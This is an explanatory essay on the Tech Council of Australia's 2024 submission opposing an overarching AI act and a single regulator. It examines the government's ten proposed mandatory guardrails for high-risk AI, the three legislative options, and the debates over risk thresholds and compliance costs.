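# The Tech Council of Australia's 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

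## What the government proposed and who the Tech Council represents

The Tech Council of Australia, the industry body for technology companies operating in the country, wrote its submission for a federal government consultation that closed on 4 October 2024. The government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or binding duties, for organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The Tech Council supported a risk-based approach to regulation, but it opposed a new overarching AI act and a single AI regulator, and favoured options that rely on established regulators.

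These positions come from two documents. The Tech Council of Australia welcomed the risk-based approach and backed options that use the expertise of existing regulators in its *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members prepared just after the government released its proposals. It opposed an act and a single regulator in its submission, from which Swan (2024) quoted two passages in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, in The Sydney Morning Herald. The briefing is weaker evidence of what the Tech Council finally told the government, because it was written before members had given their feedback.

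### The Tech Council and its members

Alex McCauley set up the Tech Council in 2021 to replace StartupAUS, according to Information Age's *Tech Council nabs LaunchVic boss Kate Cornick as new CEO*. It was meant to represent large and global firms as well as startups. Its 25 founding members, listed in the Tech Council of Australia's *About Us*, included the Australian software companies Atlassian, Canva and Culture Amp, the local arms of Google and Microsoft, and several venture capital funds. By late 2024 the council said it had over 160 member companies, in fields from business software to telecommunications and financial technology. Swan named Atlassian, Canva, Culture Amp and the telecommunications company Telstra as members when reporting on the submission. Google and Microsoft were members at the time of the government's previous AI consultation, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council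 balks at EU-style AI Act*.

Members of the Tech Council of Australia can join policy subcommittees, contribute to submissions and vote on positions on key issues, according to its *Our Members*. The organisation also tries to keep at least half its membership Australian. For the 2024 submission, it planned two briefings for members and a meeting of its Data and AI Working Group on 10 September. The submission was a collective position rather than the view of any one company.

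Damian Kassabgi, the chief executive at the time, was fairly new to the job. The Tech Council of Australia (2024) had announced his appointment on 30 April. How reported in *Labor adviser turned VC to lead Tech Council* that Kassabgi had worked for the Labor prime ministers Kevin Rudd and Julia Gillard between 2008 and 2013, then held senior public policy roles at Google, Uber, Afterpay and Block.

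The breadth of the membership matters because the government proposed to split the guardrails between developers and deployers. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, and a deployer as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both, as a software firm would seem to be if it adapts another company's model and sells the result. The department asked for views on how far a deployer could alter a model before taking on a developer's duties. For many Tech Council members, the proposal therefore raised questions about both their own duties and what they could demand from their suppliers.

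### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The process had started fifteen months earlier. *Submission* (Floreani, 2023), written for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, records that the department opened a consultation on a discussion paper on 1 June 2023 and asked how the government could mitigate the potential risks of AI, whether through regulation, standards, principles or business practices. The Tech Council welcomed the paper and made its own submission, which already rejected a European-style AI act. The Tech Council's 2023 and 2024 submissions are separate documents, but they are easy to confuse because their conclusions are similar.

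In an interim response published in January 2024, the government said it was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings and would set up an expert group to help develop them. It promised a voluntary safety standard in the meantime. According to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, the government did not choose between changing existing regulations and writing new AI laws. Kate Pounder, Kassabgi's predecessor at the Tech Council, praised the response as the best way to balance innovation with safety. The organisation had little to object to at that stage, because the government had committed to a direction but not to a legal form.

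Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, released the proposals paper on 5 September 2024 and gave the public four weeks to respond. At the launch (Husic, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*), reporters asked whether companies would face fines and whether the guardrails would be in force the following year. Husic declined to pre-empt the consultation on enforcement and gave no start date. He also cited the Tech Council's estimate that generative AI could add up to A$115 billion in economic value by 2030, and argued that Australia would need public trust in the technology to achieve this.

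### Why the government thought existing law insufficient

In 2024, Australian privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, copyright and corporations law already applied to companies that used AI, and sectors such as medical devices and financial services had their own rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted this in the proposals paper but pointed to several gaps.

One concerns who is responsible for a decision that software makes, which is unclear under many of these laws because legislators drafted them on the assumption that a human acts and decides. Many of the laws also place their obligations on the business that uses an AI system, and few apply to the company that trained the model, even where only that company could have fixed the fault.

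People may also struggle to prove that an AI system has treated them unlawfully. Discrimination law in principle protects a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, but the applicant may not know that software read the application and has no easy way to examine how the developer trained the tool. The department wanted companies to disclose more, partly so that people could use the rights they already had.

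The department's broadest complaint was that most existing law deals with harm after it has happened, through complaints and litigation, while a faulty AI system can affect many people before any court hears a case. It therefore wanted preventative duties that apply before a product reaches the market, like those Australia already imposes on medicines and medical devices. It argued that without coordinated action, sector regulators would keep setting different thresholds and penalties for the same technology.

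The department described exceptions to its own case. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had registered an enforceable code for search engines that covers AI-generated material, and finance companies already had relevant obligations. Many of the incidents in the paper also happened abroad, including Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial recognition match, and a fake audio recording that circulated before an election in Slovakia. These incidents show that AI can do harm, but not that Australian law would have failed to deal with it. The argument about developers is stronger because it rests on whom the statutes bind. The Tech Council was not persuaded, and officials who briefed ministers in June 2025 recorded its view in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting Brief* (2026) that the current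 system was sufficient for AI.

### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would have applied to AI that is high-risk because of its intended or foreseeable uses, and to general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed ten numbered duties, which fall into four groups.

Guardrails 1 and 2 cover governance. An organisation would have to set up and publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for what, how it trains staff and how it plans to comply. It would also need a risk management process for the system's whole life. It would have to contain any risk it could not eliminate, and if a risk was severe enough, it might have to reconsider deploying the system at all.

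Guardrails 3, 4 and 5 concern the AI system itself. Organisations would have to secure their systems, obtain training data legally, disclose its sources and check its quality. They would also have to test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. For example, the developer of a facial recognition system would measure its accuracy for different social groups, and developers of general-purpose models would conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous capabilities. People would have to be able to understand the system, oversee it and intervene. Where live supervision is impractical, the department wanted designs that let a person review and reverse a decision later.

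Under guardrail 6, organisations would tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system. They would also make best efforts to ensure others can detect AI-generated content. Guardrail 7 would require deployers to run an internal complaints process for people to contest outcomes.

Guardrails 8, 9 and 10 would require organisations to give others evidence about their AI systems. Developers would explain their systems' capabilities, limits and risks to deployers, and deployers would report serious failures back. Both would keep records for the authorities. A company training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. Finally, organisations would have to complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates and certifies that a system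 meets the guardrails, before putting the system on the market. They would repeat it periodically and after any change that significantly affected compliance. The department had not settled who would carry out the assessments, but listed developers themselves, third parties, and government bodies or regulators as options. The choice would greatly affect the burden, since a company that certifies its own product does not have to wait for an outside assessor.

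On the same day, the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which also has ten guardrails. The first nine closely match the mandatory set. The tenth is to engage with the people an organisation's systems affect and evaluate their needs, in place of the proposals paper's conformity assessment, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*. Unlike the mandatory guardrails, the standard is for every organisation, whatever the level of risk, although its first version focuses on deployers because they make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI. It creates no new legal duties, as the department's *The 10 guardrails* makes clear. A company that adopted it would have done much of the preparation for the mandatory regime without having to certify anything. The Tech Council supported the standard's release in its briefing for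 members.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three legal routes and did not state a preference. The duties would be much the same under each, but the routes differ in which statute would contain them and who could act when a company ignores them. Applying the testing duty to two products shows the difference. One is diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. The other, which the department gave as an example of high-risk AI, is a tool that scans CVs and decides which applicants are suitable.

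Option 1, the domain specific approach, would adapt existing regulatory frameworks to include the guardrails. Agencies would review their own laws and add a testing duty to each one that lacked it. For the diagnostic software, the duty would be part of therapeutic goods law, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, would enforce it. For the CV scanner, the government would have to choose a suitable law from those that already touch on hiring, and that law's regulator would enforce the duty. The department warned that this option could introduce duties that apply before sale only where the existing framework already allows them. Therapeutic goods law allows them, but if the law chosen for the CV scanner did not, its developer could sell the tool without testing it first.

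Under Option 2, the framework approach, parliament would pass one new law containing common definitions, the threshold for high risk and the text of the guardrails. The testing duty would have the same wording for both products, but nobody could enforce it until parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce it with the penalties they already have. Mondaq's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* gives the example of privacy law, where the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner would act on breaches of the AI provisions. The duty would apply only to those covered by the amended laws, so if it were attached to a law that binds only employers, it might not apply to the company that built the CV scanner.

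Option 3, the whole of economy approach, would create an AI act with duties enforceable in their own right. Its testing duty would bind developers directly, including the maker of the CV scanner. An independent AI regulator would enforce the act, and it could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Existing regulators would keep their functions, and the department planned to let a sector's own law take precedence where it met or exceeded the act's standard. The diagnostic software might therefore stay with the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The Tech Council objected to a "single regulator for AI", but in the department's version of Option 3 the central regulator would cover the gaps between existing regulators rather than oversee every use of AI.

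The consultation drew over 300 submissions, and most submitters agreed to publication, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Swan reported on the morning of 16 October 2024 that Husic would release 256 of them that day. By the next day, 275 were online, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) in *Taking responsibility*, an article for the law firm MinterEllison. Husic described the support for action on high-risk AI as overwhelming, but submitters disagreed over which of the three routes to take.

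## An AI act or existing laws and regulators

According to Swan, submitters split mostly by type of organisation. Human rights organisations, media companies, peak groups and many academic institutions wanted a standalone act like the European Union's. The Tech Council, Atlassian and Australia's four biggest banks did not.

Swan reported that the Tech Council opposed an overarching act and a single regulator, but not which of the three options it endorsed. That opposition rules out Option 3, the economy-wide act. The Tech Council could still have supported Option 1, which would amend existing laws one by one. It could probably also have supported Option 2, a framework law enforced by existing regulators, although it may have considered this new AI statute "overarching". Its September briefing to members does not show which of the two it preferred, because both use the expertise of existing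 regulators. It is therefore safer to describe the Tech Council as an opponent of Option 3 than as a supporter of Option 1.

Its other public statements that year do not settle the question either. Tech Council representatives answered questions at a Senate inquiry into the adoption of AI on 21 May 2024 and sent further written answers the next month, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*. The committee drew on those answers in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report, and quoted the Tech Council's view that transparency is a key principle of responsible AI adoption. The hearing took place more than three months before the government published the three options. When the proposals paper came out in September, SmartCompany quoted Kassabgi as supporting both the paper and the voluntary standard and calling them a crucial step towards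 balanced regulation. He could support the paper and still oppose Option 3, because the department had not stated a preference.

The Tech Council of Australia's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, explains the council's reasoning more fully. Its passage on a single regulator closely matches the one Swan quoted in 2024, so it is a reasonable guide to the argument. However, it was written for a state government and before the ten guardrails were public.

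### How much existing law already covers

The argument starts from the claim that AI is already regulated. In 2023 the Tech Council of Australia called it a myth that AI was unregulated. It cited much the same laws as the department later did, and called the general ones technology-neutral, meaning that they apply whatever technology a company uses. It also noted that one sector regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, had already published guidance on software that counts as a medical device. Pounder had made the same point in a Tech Council statement when the government opened its first consultation. That statement also welcomed the plan to assess existing laws before looking for gaps.

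The Tech Council therefore concluded that a single AI act would be counterproductive. It compared AI with manufacturing, which also produces many kinds of product for many settings and which Australia has never tried to govern with one act. Medicines, food and general consumer goods each have their own rules and regulators. The Tech Council argued that putting AI law on top of technology-neutral law would add complexity and confusion.

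Some organisations with no commercial stake in AI partly agreed. According to the Parliament of Australia, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay told the Senate inquiry that discrimination law already covers new technology and that governments should adapt existing laws before regulating any remaining gaps. In the 2023 consultation, the Law Council of Australia, the lawyers' peak body, advised against a comprehensive AI act. It preferred to expand current legislation and add targeted new laws where necessary, but did not think a voluntary code would be enough. Its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) described the proposals paper as thoughtfully prepared and noted the paper's premise that current law may not adequately remedy some harms.

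A law can cover a harm without doing much to prevent it. This was the department's broadest complaint, and the Tech Council's list of statutes does not answer it. The Tech Council had itself identified gaps in the existing system in 2023. It said regulators had not made clear how current laws apply to AI or how they would enforce them, that privacy and copyright law were out of date, and that nobody had settled who is responsible for what along the chain from developer to user. The last point is close to the department's strongest complaint, so the two sides agreed on much of the problem even though they disagreed on how to fix it.

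The comparison with manufacturing also helps the Tech Council less than it first appears. Specialist regulators deal with medicines and food, but the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, handles product safety across the economy, as the Tech Council noted. It therefore covers products such as toasters, which have no specialist regulator. Under Option 3, the central AI regulator would do something similar for AI products that no specialist supervises.

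Not all consumer groups put an AI act first. CPRC (2024), a consumer policy think tank, warned that bespoke AI rules would be hard for consumers and businesses to navigate if the general law remained weak. That warning is consistent with the Tech Council's submission, but CPRC wanted to strengthen the general law considerably, with a ban on unfair trading, a reformed Privacy Act, a general duty to supply safe data-driven products and more money for enforcement. Using existing law can mean leaving companies' obligations roughly as they are or adding substantially to them, and the Tech Council and CPRC were far apart on that.

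### Sector regulators and the developers they do not supervise

The Tech Council of Australia argued for sector regulators because the risk of an AI system depends on its use. Software that sorts a company's internal documents poses different risks from software that supports surgery or policing, and the Council said a regulator who knows the setting is best placed to judge those risks. It wanted these regulators to keep writing guidance and rules for their own fields.

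Two of the regulators concerned took a similar view. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees companies and financial services, preferred Options 1 and 2 in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) because they would overlap least with existing regulation. The OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, warned that an AI-specific regulator could create duplication and confusion, and suggested a framework approach, which it expected to improve coordination between regulators. Both agencies know how overlapping regimes work in practice, but they also have an interest in the options they favoured, under which they would keep or extend their own responsibilities.

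A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications already answers to ASIC for its conduct as a lender and to the OAIC for how it handles personal information. Under Option 3 it might also answer to an AI regulator, and could have to document the same test or report the same failure more than once. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the Senate inquiry that Europe faced this problem because the EU's AI Act and its data protection law overlap and could duplicate requirements. The department's plan to let equivalent sector law take precedence would help where a sector's rules match a guardrail completely. If they match only part of it, the bank would still have to work out which regime governs the rest.

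Option 1 also has a duplication problem, which opponents of an act tended not to mention. If ASIC and the OAIC each put the guardrails into their own statutes, the bank could face two versions of the testing duty, with different definitions. A framework law would reduce that risk because every regulator would work from the same text. Concern about duplication is therefore a better argument for Option 2 than for amending laws one at a time. The Financial Services Council, which represents companies in that sector, chose Option 2, though it wanted a light-touch, principles-based law that left ample room for industry self-regulation.

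Developers are a harder problem for the Tech Council's position. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and licenses it to a bank, a maker of diagnostic software and a recruitment agency. ASIC supervises the bank, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration supervises the diagnostic product. The recruitment agency must obey discrimination law, but no specialist regulator checks its software before use. If a fault in the model's training affects all three, each regulator can pursue the customer it supervises, and that customer must then rely on its contract to get information or a repair from the developer. A large bank may manage that, but a small recruitment agency probably will not. Consumer or privacy law might apply to the developer directly, but the developer belongs to no sector, so no sector regulator is responsible for examining the model as a whole.

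ASIC preferred Options 1 and 2, so it carries some weight that it conceded the point in part, accepting that Option 3 might better suit the guardrails that apply along the supply chain. Even the Financial Services Council asked for guidance on how the guardrails would apply to third parties that supply AI through software but are not the main developer or deployer. Parliament could extend Options 1 and 2 to such companies through a statute that binds developers in every industry, but it would then have to assign an agency to supervise them, and the result would be fairly close to Option 3.

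Overseas companies build many of the models Australians use, and an AI act would have little effect on them if the regulator could not make them comply. In evidence to the Senate inquiry, the Kingston AI Group argued against trying to regulate an industry based largely overseas. According to the Parliament of Australia, it instead proposed a central audit body that would hold AI companies to their statements about their products.

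Supporters of Option 3 wanted a law that applies by default, so that coverage would not depend on a product's sector. ACCAN, the consumer body for communications, supported mandatory preventative duties across the economy as a baseline for government and business, with the option of domain-specific rules. That option answers much of the Tech Council's complaint that one size does not fit all, since specialist regulators could still adapt the rules to their fields. The consumer organisation CHOICE also supported an act, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended an act alongside a national investment plan for AI capability, so the Academy evidently did not see an act as hostile to an Australian AI industry.

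The Senate committee that heard the Tech Council's evidence sided with these groups. It thought that reforming one law at a time would miss some rights and protections, and it noted that support for adapting existing law came particularly from the big technology companies developing general-purpose models, according to the Parliament of Australia. It accepted that an act could cause undesirable duplication, but judged that the benefits of coordination and coverage outweighed this.

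### Whether a new regulator would cost more and know less

The submission's best-known phrase is that a regulator would be "time-consuming and costly". The quotation omits the subject of the original sentence, which Swan supplied in square brackets as a new regulator. The newspaper's headline applied the phrase to AI laws in general, but on Swan's reading the Tech Council was objecting to the creation of a new agency, which Option 3 did not require. The objection therefore applies to only one version of the option, and the Tech Council's case against an act in any form depends on its other arguments.

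The quoted passages give no estimate of the time or money. The claim is plausible, because a new agency needs legislation, a budget and staff, and people with the right technical skills are scarce. But Options 1 and 2 also take time, since both depend on amending existing statutes, and the Senate committee feared that parliament would have to amend them often as the technology changed. The Tech Council's comparison would need to include that work.

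The choice also affects who pays, because the public budget funds a new regulator while companies bear the cost of dealing with several, which is hardest on small firms. Science & Technology Australia's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), from the peak body for scientists and technologists, favoured an AI act and an AI agency that would serve as a single point of contact, partly to reduce the burden on small firms. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the think tank Per Capita, likewise called for an AI Commissioner who could regulate across the whole economy under a new act. The Tech Council represents both established software companies and startups. An established company with a compliance team may find five familiar regulators easier to deal with than one unfamiliar one,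 whereas a startup selling its first product might well prefer the single agency.

The Tech Council's more interesting objection is that a new regulator would probably lead to "siloed expertise and capability across government entities" and discourage the wider improvement in skills that digital regulation requires, including on matters beyond AI. The reasoning seems to be that an AI agency would attract the few public servants who understand the technology, and other regulators would begin to treat AI as somebody else's job. As AI spread into the products they oversee, those regulators would become less able to do their own work when they most needed to understand the technology.

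The Tech Council's prediction that knowledge of AI would collect in one agency is plausible but untested, since the passages Swan quoted contain no example of a specialist regulator that drained skills from the rest of government. The Senate committee also warned of silos, but it expected them under Option 1, where it feared that rules on AI would be scattered across many agencies and become inconsistent. A central agency that trained and advised other regulators might avoid both problems. Under the department's version of Option 3, those regulators would keep their functions, and so would have a reason to build expertise.

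The Tech Council of Australia had also complained in 2023 that regulators were not telling companies how existing law applied to AI. That is a good reason to invest in regulators' skills, as the Council recommended. But it also means the system the Council wanted to rely on was not yet working well by the Council's own account, and would need time and money before it did.

### What the Tech Council wanted instead

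In its submission to the 2023 federal consultation, the Tech Council proposed an expert body instead of a regulator, according to an undated InnovationAus article. The body could be temporary or permanent, and its members would have technical, legal, academic and industry backgrounds. It would help individual regulators build AI skills and advise them on how existing laws apply. The Tech Council also suggested that the federal government consider expanding the New South Wales model nationally. In that state, a chief data scientist and an assurance framework guide the government's own use of AI.

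In its state submission, the Tech Council of Australia also wanted regulators to clarify and enforce existing law, parliaments to reform it where there were gaps, and Australia to follow international technical standards so that local companies could sell abroad without redesigning their products. It cited the United Kingdom as a country that supports its regulators with expert advice and coordination. The British example was less clear-cut by the time of the 2024 submission, because the new Starmer government had announced in July that it would introduce an AI bill.

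Both sides of the debate appealed to foreign practice. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate inquiry that the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, had recommended against rules that were inconsistent with or stricter than those overseas. The Commission also made its own submission on the guardrails, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). Its earlier recommendation limits how strict Australian law should be but is not enough by itself to decide among the three options. The Senate committee argued that an act would be consistent with Europe, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, but in late 2024 there was no common overseas model for Australia to match. Canada's bill was still before its parliament, and the American federal approach relied mainly on guidelines.

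The Tech Council's core position did not change between 2023 and 2024, and it repeated its warning about isolated expertise almost word for word. Its 2024 remark about evolving "coordination mechanisms" is also consistent with its earlier proposal for an expert body, although Swan did not report whether the council proposed one again.

The complaint about time and cost appears in the 2024 quotations but not in the 2023 passage on a regulator. The Tech Council's earlier warning about investment is missing from the 2024 quotations, but Swan quoted only two passages, so this is weak evidence that the Tech Council had dropped it. According to InnovationAus, the Tech Council had warned that new AI-specific law would risk driving capability and investment offshore if Australia combined it with more restrictive rules in areas such as copyright. In the state version, the investment would leave New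 South Wales instead. Neither version predicted that an AI act alone would drive companies away.

The government had meanwhile adopted something like the expert body. It appointed a temporary AI Expert Group in February 2024 and funded a permanent advisory body in that year's budget, as the Parliament of Australia recorded. The temporary group was to advise ministers on guardrails, whereas the Tech Council had wanted experts to work alongside regulators. Even that arrangement would not have solved the problem of developers, because experts can explain to a regulator how its statute applies to an AI model but cannot give it power over a company that the statute does not bind.

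## The definition of high risk and the cost of compliance

A company would first have to work out whether the guardrails covered its AI, whichever law contained them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two ways to class AI as high-risk, one based on a system's uses and the other on how general its model is.

### Six principles and one broad category

Under the first route, an organisation would assess the intended and foreseeable uses of its system against six principles:

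- (a) unjustified harm to a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or "similarly significant effects" on a person
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
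- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

Principle (f) largely determines which systems count as high risk, because almost any useful system carries some risk under the other five. The University of Sydney, in its *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, said this principle was too unclear for an organisation to know what reaches the threshold. It wanted likelihood to count as well as severity, and asked whether organisations should rate a risk before or after adding safeguards. The department's commentary mentions both likelihood and safeguards, but the principle mentions neither, so a redraft could at least add them.

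The threshold for high risk is a harder problem. The Australian Information Industry Association, a separate industry body from the Tech Council, asked in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) whether one principle was enough to make a system high-risk or whether several had to apply. The department wanted organisations to consider the principles as a whole, which rules out a simple count but leaves each organisation to decide how much harm makes a system high-risk.

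The second route covers general-purpose AI whatever its use. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The proposals paper is inconsistent about which models this route covers. One passage limits the category to advanced, highly capable models, but a later one proposes guardrails for all general-purpose models. Only the later proposal would cover a small language model that answers questions about delivery times. The department also asked whether to set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 floating point operations (arithmetic steps).

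Even the broad version has an unclear boundary. Under the department's definitions, people can adapt a general-purpose model to new purposes but would have to redesign a narrow one. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, could not see a clear difference between adapting and redesigning a model. It gave the example of a simple statistical model that classifies flowers, which might count as general-purpose if someone reworked it to classify trees. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a flower classifier, but companies with less trivial models would also have to rely on the regulator's restraint.

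The University of Sydney also opposed guardrails for every general-purpose model, although it supported an AI act. It ran several chatbots built on such models, and thought its policy and procedure chatbot could be high-risk if released to students but not if restricted to selected staff who understood its limitations. Swinburne University of Technology (2024), by contrast, wanted general-purpose AI in the high-risk category because of its broad capabilities. The employers' organisation Ai Group, in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, called including general-purpose AI understandable but wanted clearer indicators.

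The department's reasoning is persuasive for the most capable models but weak for small ones. The EU's law deals with this by setting minimum duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A similar division in Australia would have answered much of the criticism.

### Principles or a fixed list of uses

The EU's act and Canada's bill list high-risk uses, which between them cover areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing and the courts. A company can quickly check whether its use is on a list, and Per Capita wanted Australia to specify high-risk settings in this way. The department leaned towards principles because a list can capture harmless uses and may not keep up with new ones, but it asked for views on both approaches.

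The fullest case against relying on a list came from the Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney whose co-director sat on the government's AI expert group. It argued that if a list covered all AI in healthcare, a tool that manages hospital stationery would be high-risk. A supermarket tool that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might be left out, because supermarkets seem low-stakes. These examples are good objections to a list of whole sectors, but the European list names particular uses. It includes remote biometric identification, which would probably cover the supermarket tool, and it exempts narrow procedural tasks.

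Principles can also capture too much. The Reserve Bank asked whether a machine learning model would be high-risk if it supplied one of many inputs to an economic forecast or a policy decision. It has used such models for years. The six principles do not specify how large a part AI must play in a decision for it to count as high-risk.

Several submitters therefore wanted a mixture, though their versions would have produced very different laws. The Human Technology Institute would treat listed uses as one factor in a risk matrix, alongside the likelihood of harm, existing safeguards and public benefits. It still wanted a "nuanced process to assess AI risk" a year later, according to UTS (2025). The Australian Information Industry Association wanted a short list and a test of clear and imminent harm. Its examples of high-risk uses included exploiting vulnerable people and using emotion recognition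 to punish workers or students. The EU bans exploitative AI and emotion recognition at work and in education, as Swan reported, so the association's threshold for "high-risk" would have been close to the EU's threshold for a ban. A biased hiring tool might not meet the association's threshold, because the harm is lost opportunities spread across many applicants.

### What the Tech Council asked

In its September briefing, the Tech Council of Australia told members there were open questions about the principles, the thresholds and how these would apply to organisations. It asked whether organisations would assess themselves or someone else would decide. It also raised questions about enforcement and compliance for organisations that use AI models in high-risk settings.

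The briefing contained no answers. Neither of the passages Swan quoted from the final submission covers lists, general-purpose models, the split between developers and deployers, or conformity assessment. The Australian Information Industry Association's views on those subjects do not show what the Tech Council thinks, even though both groups represent technology companies.

In the proposals paper, the department wrote the principles for organisations to apply to their own systems, but it did not propose a way for them to have the result confirmed. The Human Technology Institute pointed out that a company that misjudged its own system could skip duties it owed or pay for work it did not need to do, and it recommended that companies be able to ask a regulator or other independent authority to review their assessment. This would probably give companies more certainty than any redrafting of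 the principles. But the service would need staff, and if Australia relied on existing regulators, it is not obvious which of them would review a product sold to every industry.

Enforcement would depend on the legal route, and under Options 1 and 2 a deployer's exposure could vary by sector. The institute suggested requiring only "reasonable steps" to comply, a standard Australian companies already know from online safety law. This would make compliance easier. It also wanted the law to presume that an organisation is liable for decisions it makes with AI unless it can show that someone else was responsible, which would give deployers a strong reason to keep good records.

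### An illustration: a recruitment tool

Suppose a retailer with 60 staff uses software to read CVs and reject unsuitable applicants. A small Australian company built the software on a general-purpose model from an overseas developer. The software is much like the CV scanner in the department's examples.

The tool raises concerns under principle (a) because it could discriminate by sex, race, age or disability, and under (c) because it affects access to work. If its errors fall mostly on one group, (d) also applies. Physical safety is barely relevant, and one retailer's hiring will not affect the whole economy, although a tool used by thousands of employers might have wider effects. Under (f), the retailer would consider how many people apply, how likely the tool is to reject them wrongly and whether anyone checks its decisions. The tool is fairly clearly high-risk if it rejects people by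 itself. If it only summarises CVs and a manager reads every application, the retailer could reasonably decide that it is not high-risk, though the tool's maker might disagree.

The overseas developer would have to manage the risks inherent in its model, test it for dangerous capabilities, document its training data and complete a conformity assessment. It would also have to tell the toolmaker about the model's capabilities and limits.

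The toolmaker is a developer because it adapts a model and combines it with other software, and it is probably a deployer too because it supplies the result to customers. As a developer, it would test the tool's accuracy for different groups of applicants, design it so that a person can oversee it, keep technical records and complete its own conformity assessment before selling it. Some of this work depends on information that only the overseas developer has. The department wanted developers to share their data sources while protecting trade secrets, but did not say how much they could withhold. The Australian Information Industry Association objected to disclosing training data and argued that testing a model's outputs gives more information about its performance. Output tests would show whether this tool rejects more women than men, but might not show why.

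The retailer would have lighter duties. It would follow the toolmaker's instructions, train the manager who oversees the tool, tell applicants that AI is involved, handle complaints, monitor results, keep records and report serious failures. The Human Technology Institute wanted deployers to be able to rely on a developer's test results as long as they used the system as intended. But if the retailer retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it might become a developer and could need a new conformity assessment.

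Conformity assessment could be the toolmaker's largest expense. The association opposed compulsory third-party audits because AI auditors have no agreed professional standards. The institute agreed that auditing was immature but did not think self-assessment would be enough. It preferred outside auditors for most high-risk systems and a regulator for the most dangerous. It warned that companies had sidestepped New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software or failed to publish poor results. An audit requirement can therefore cost money without protecting job applicants, unless the law specifies what auditors must check and publish.

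If the retailer used the same general-purpose model to fill in payroll forms from timesheets, the first route would impose no guardrails on it, because the department gave a similar use as an example of one unlikely to be high-risk. The overseas developer would still have duties under the second route. The University of Sydney asked whether that route captured only general-purpose models or also every system built on them. If it captured both, the retailer would need a complaints process and compliance records for its payroll software. This ambiguity could affect costs for companies that only use AI more than anything in the six principles.

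### Three kinds of cost

The public budget would bear most of the cost of the new regulator, which the Tech Council called "time-consuming and costly". The recruitment example concerns companies' own compliance costs, which would exist under all three legal options. A third cost is that companies might invest less in AI and use it less because of the rules.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that record keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms, but neither the proposals paper nor the quoted Tech Council passages give a dollar figure. Ai Group also gave no figure, but said smaller firms might have to hire compliance staff or consultants, pay for new technology and training, and divert money from research. Ai Group also worried that duties to monitor a system after sale would bind suppliers and customers to each other for longer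 than usual, which could keep small developers out of the market.

These concerns are plausible, but they apply more to the toolmaker than to the retailer. Developers would have to do most of the testing, technical documentation and conformity assessment, and a startup would have to spread the cost over far fewer sales than a large company would. The guardrails would therefore have burdened some of the Tech Council's own members more than others.

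Submitters suggested many ways to reduce the burden on small firms. Ai Group asked for grants, templates, a phased start and certification tiered by company size. The Australian Information Industry Association proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which small firms could try out AI systems before meeting every requirement. The Human Technology Institute wanted practical guidance for small firms, preference in government purchasing for companies that comply, and some reduction in their legal liability. The department suggested less detailed records for smaller firms, as in Europe. Most of these measures would work under any of the legal options, so the burden on small firms is a better argument for adjusting the guardrails than for rejecting an act.

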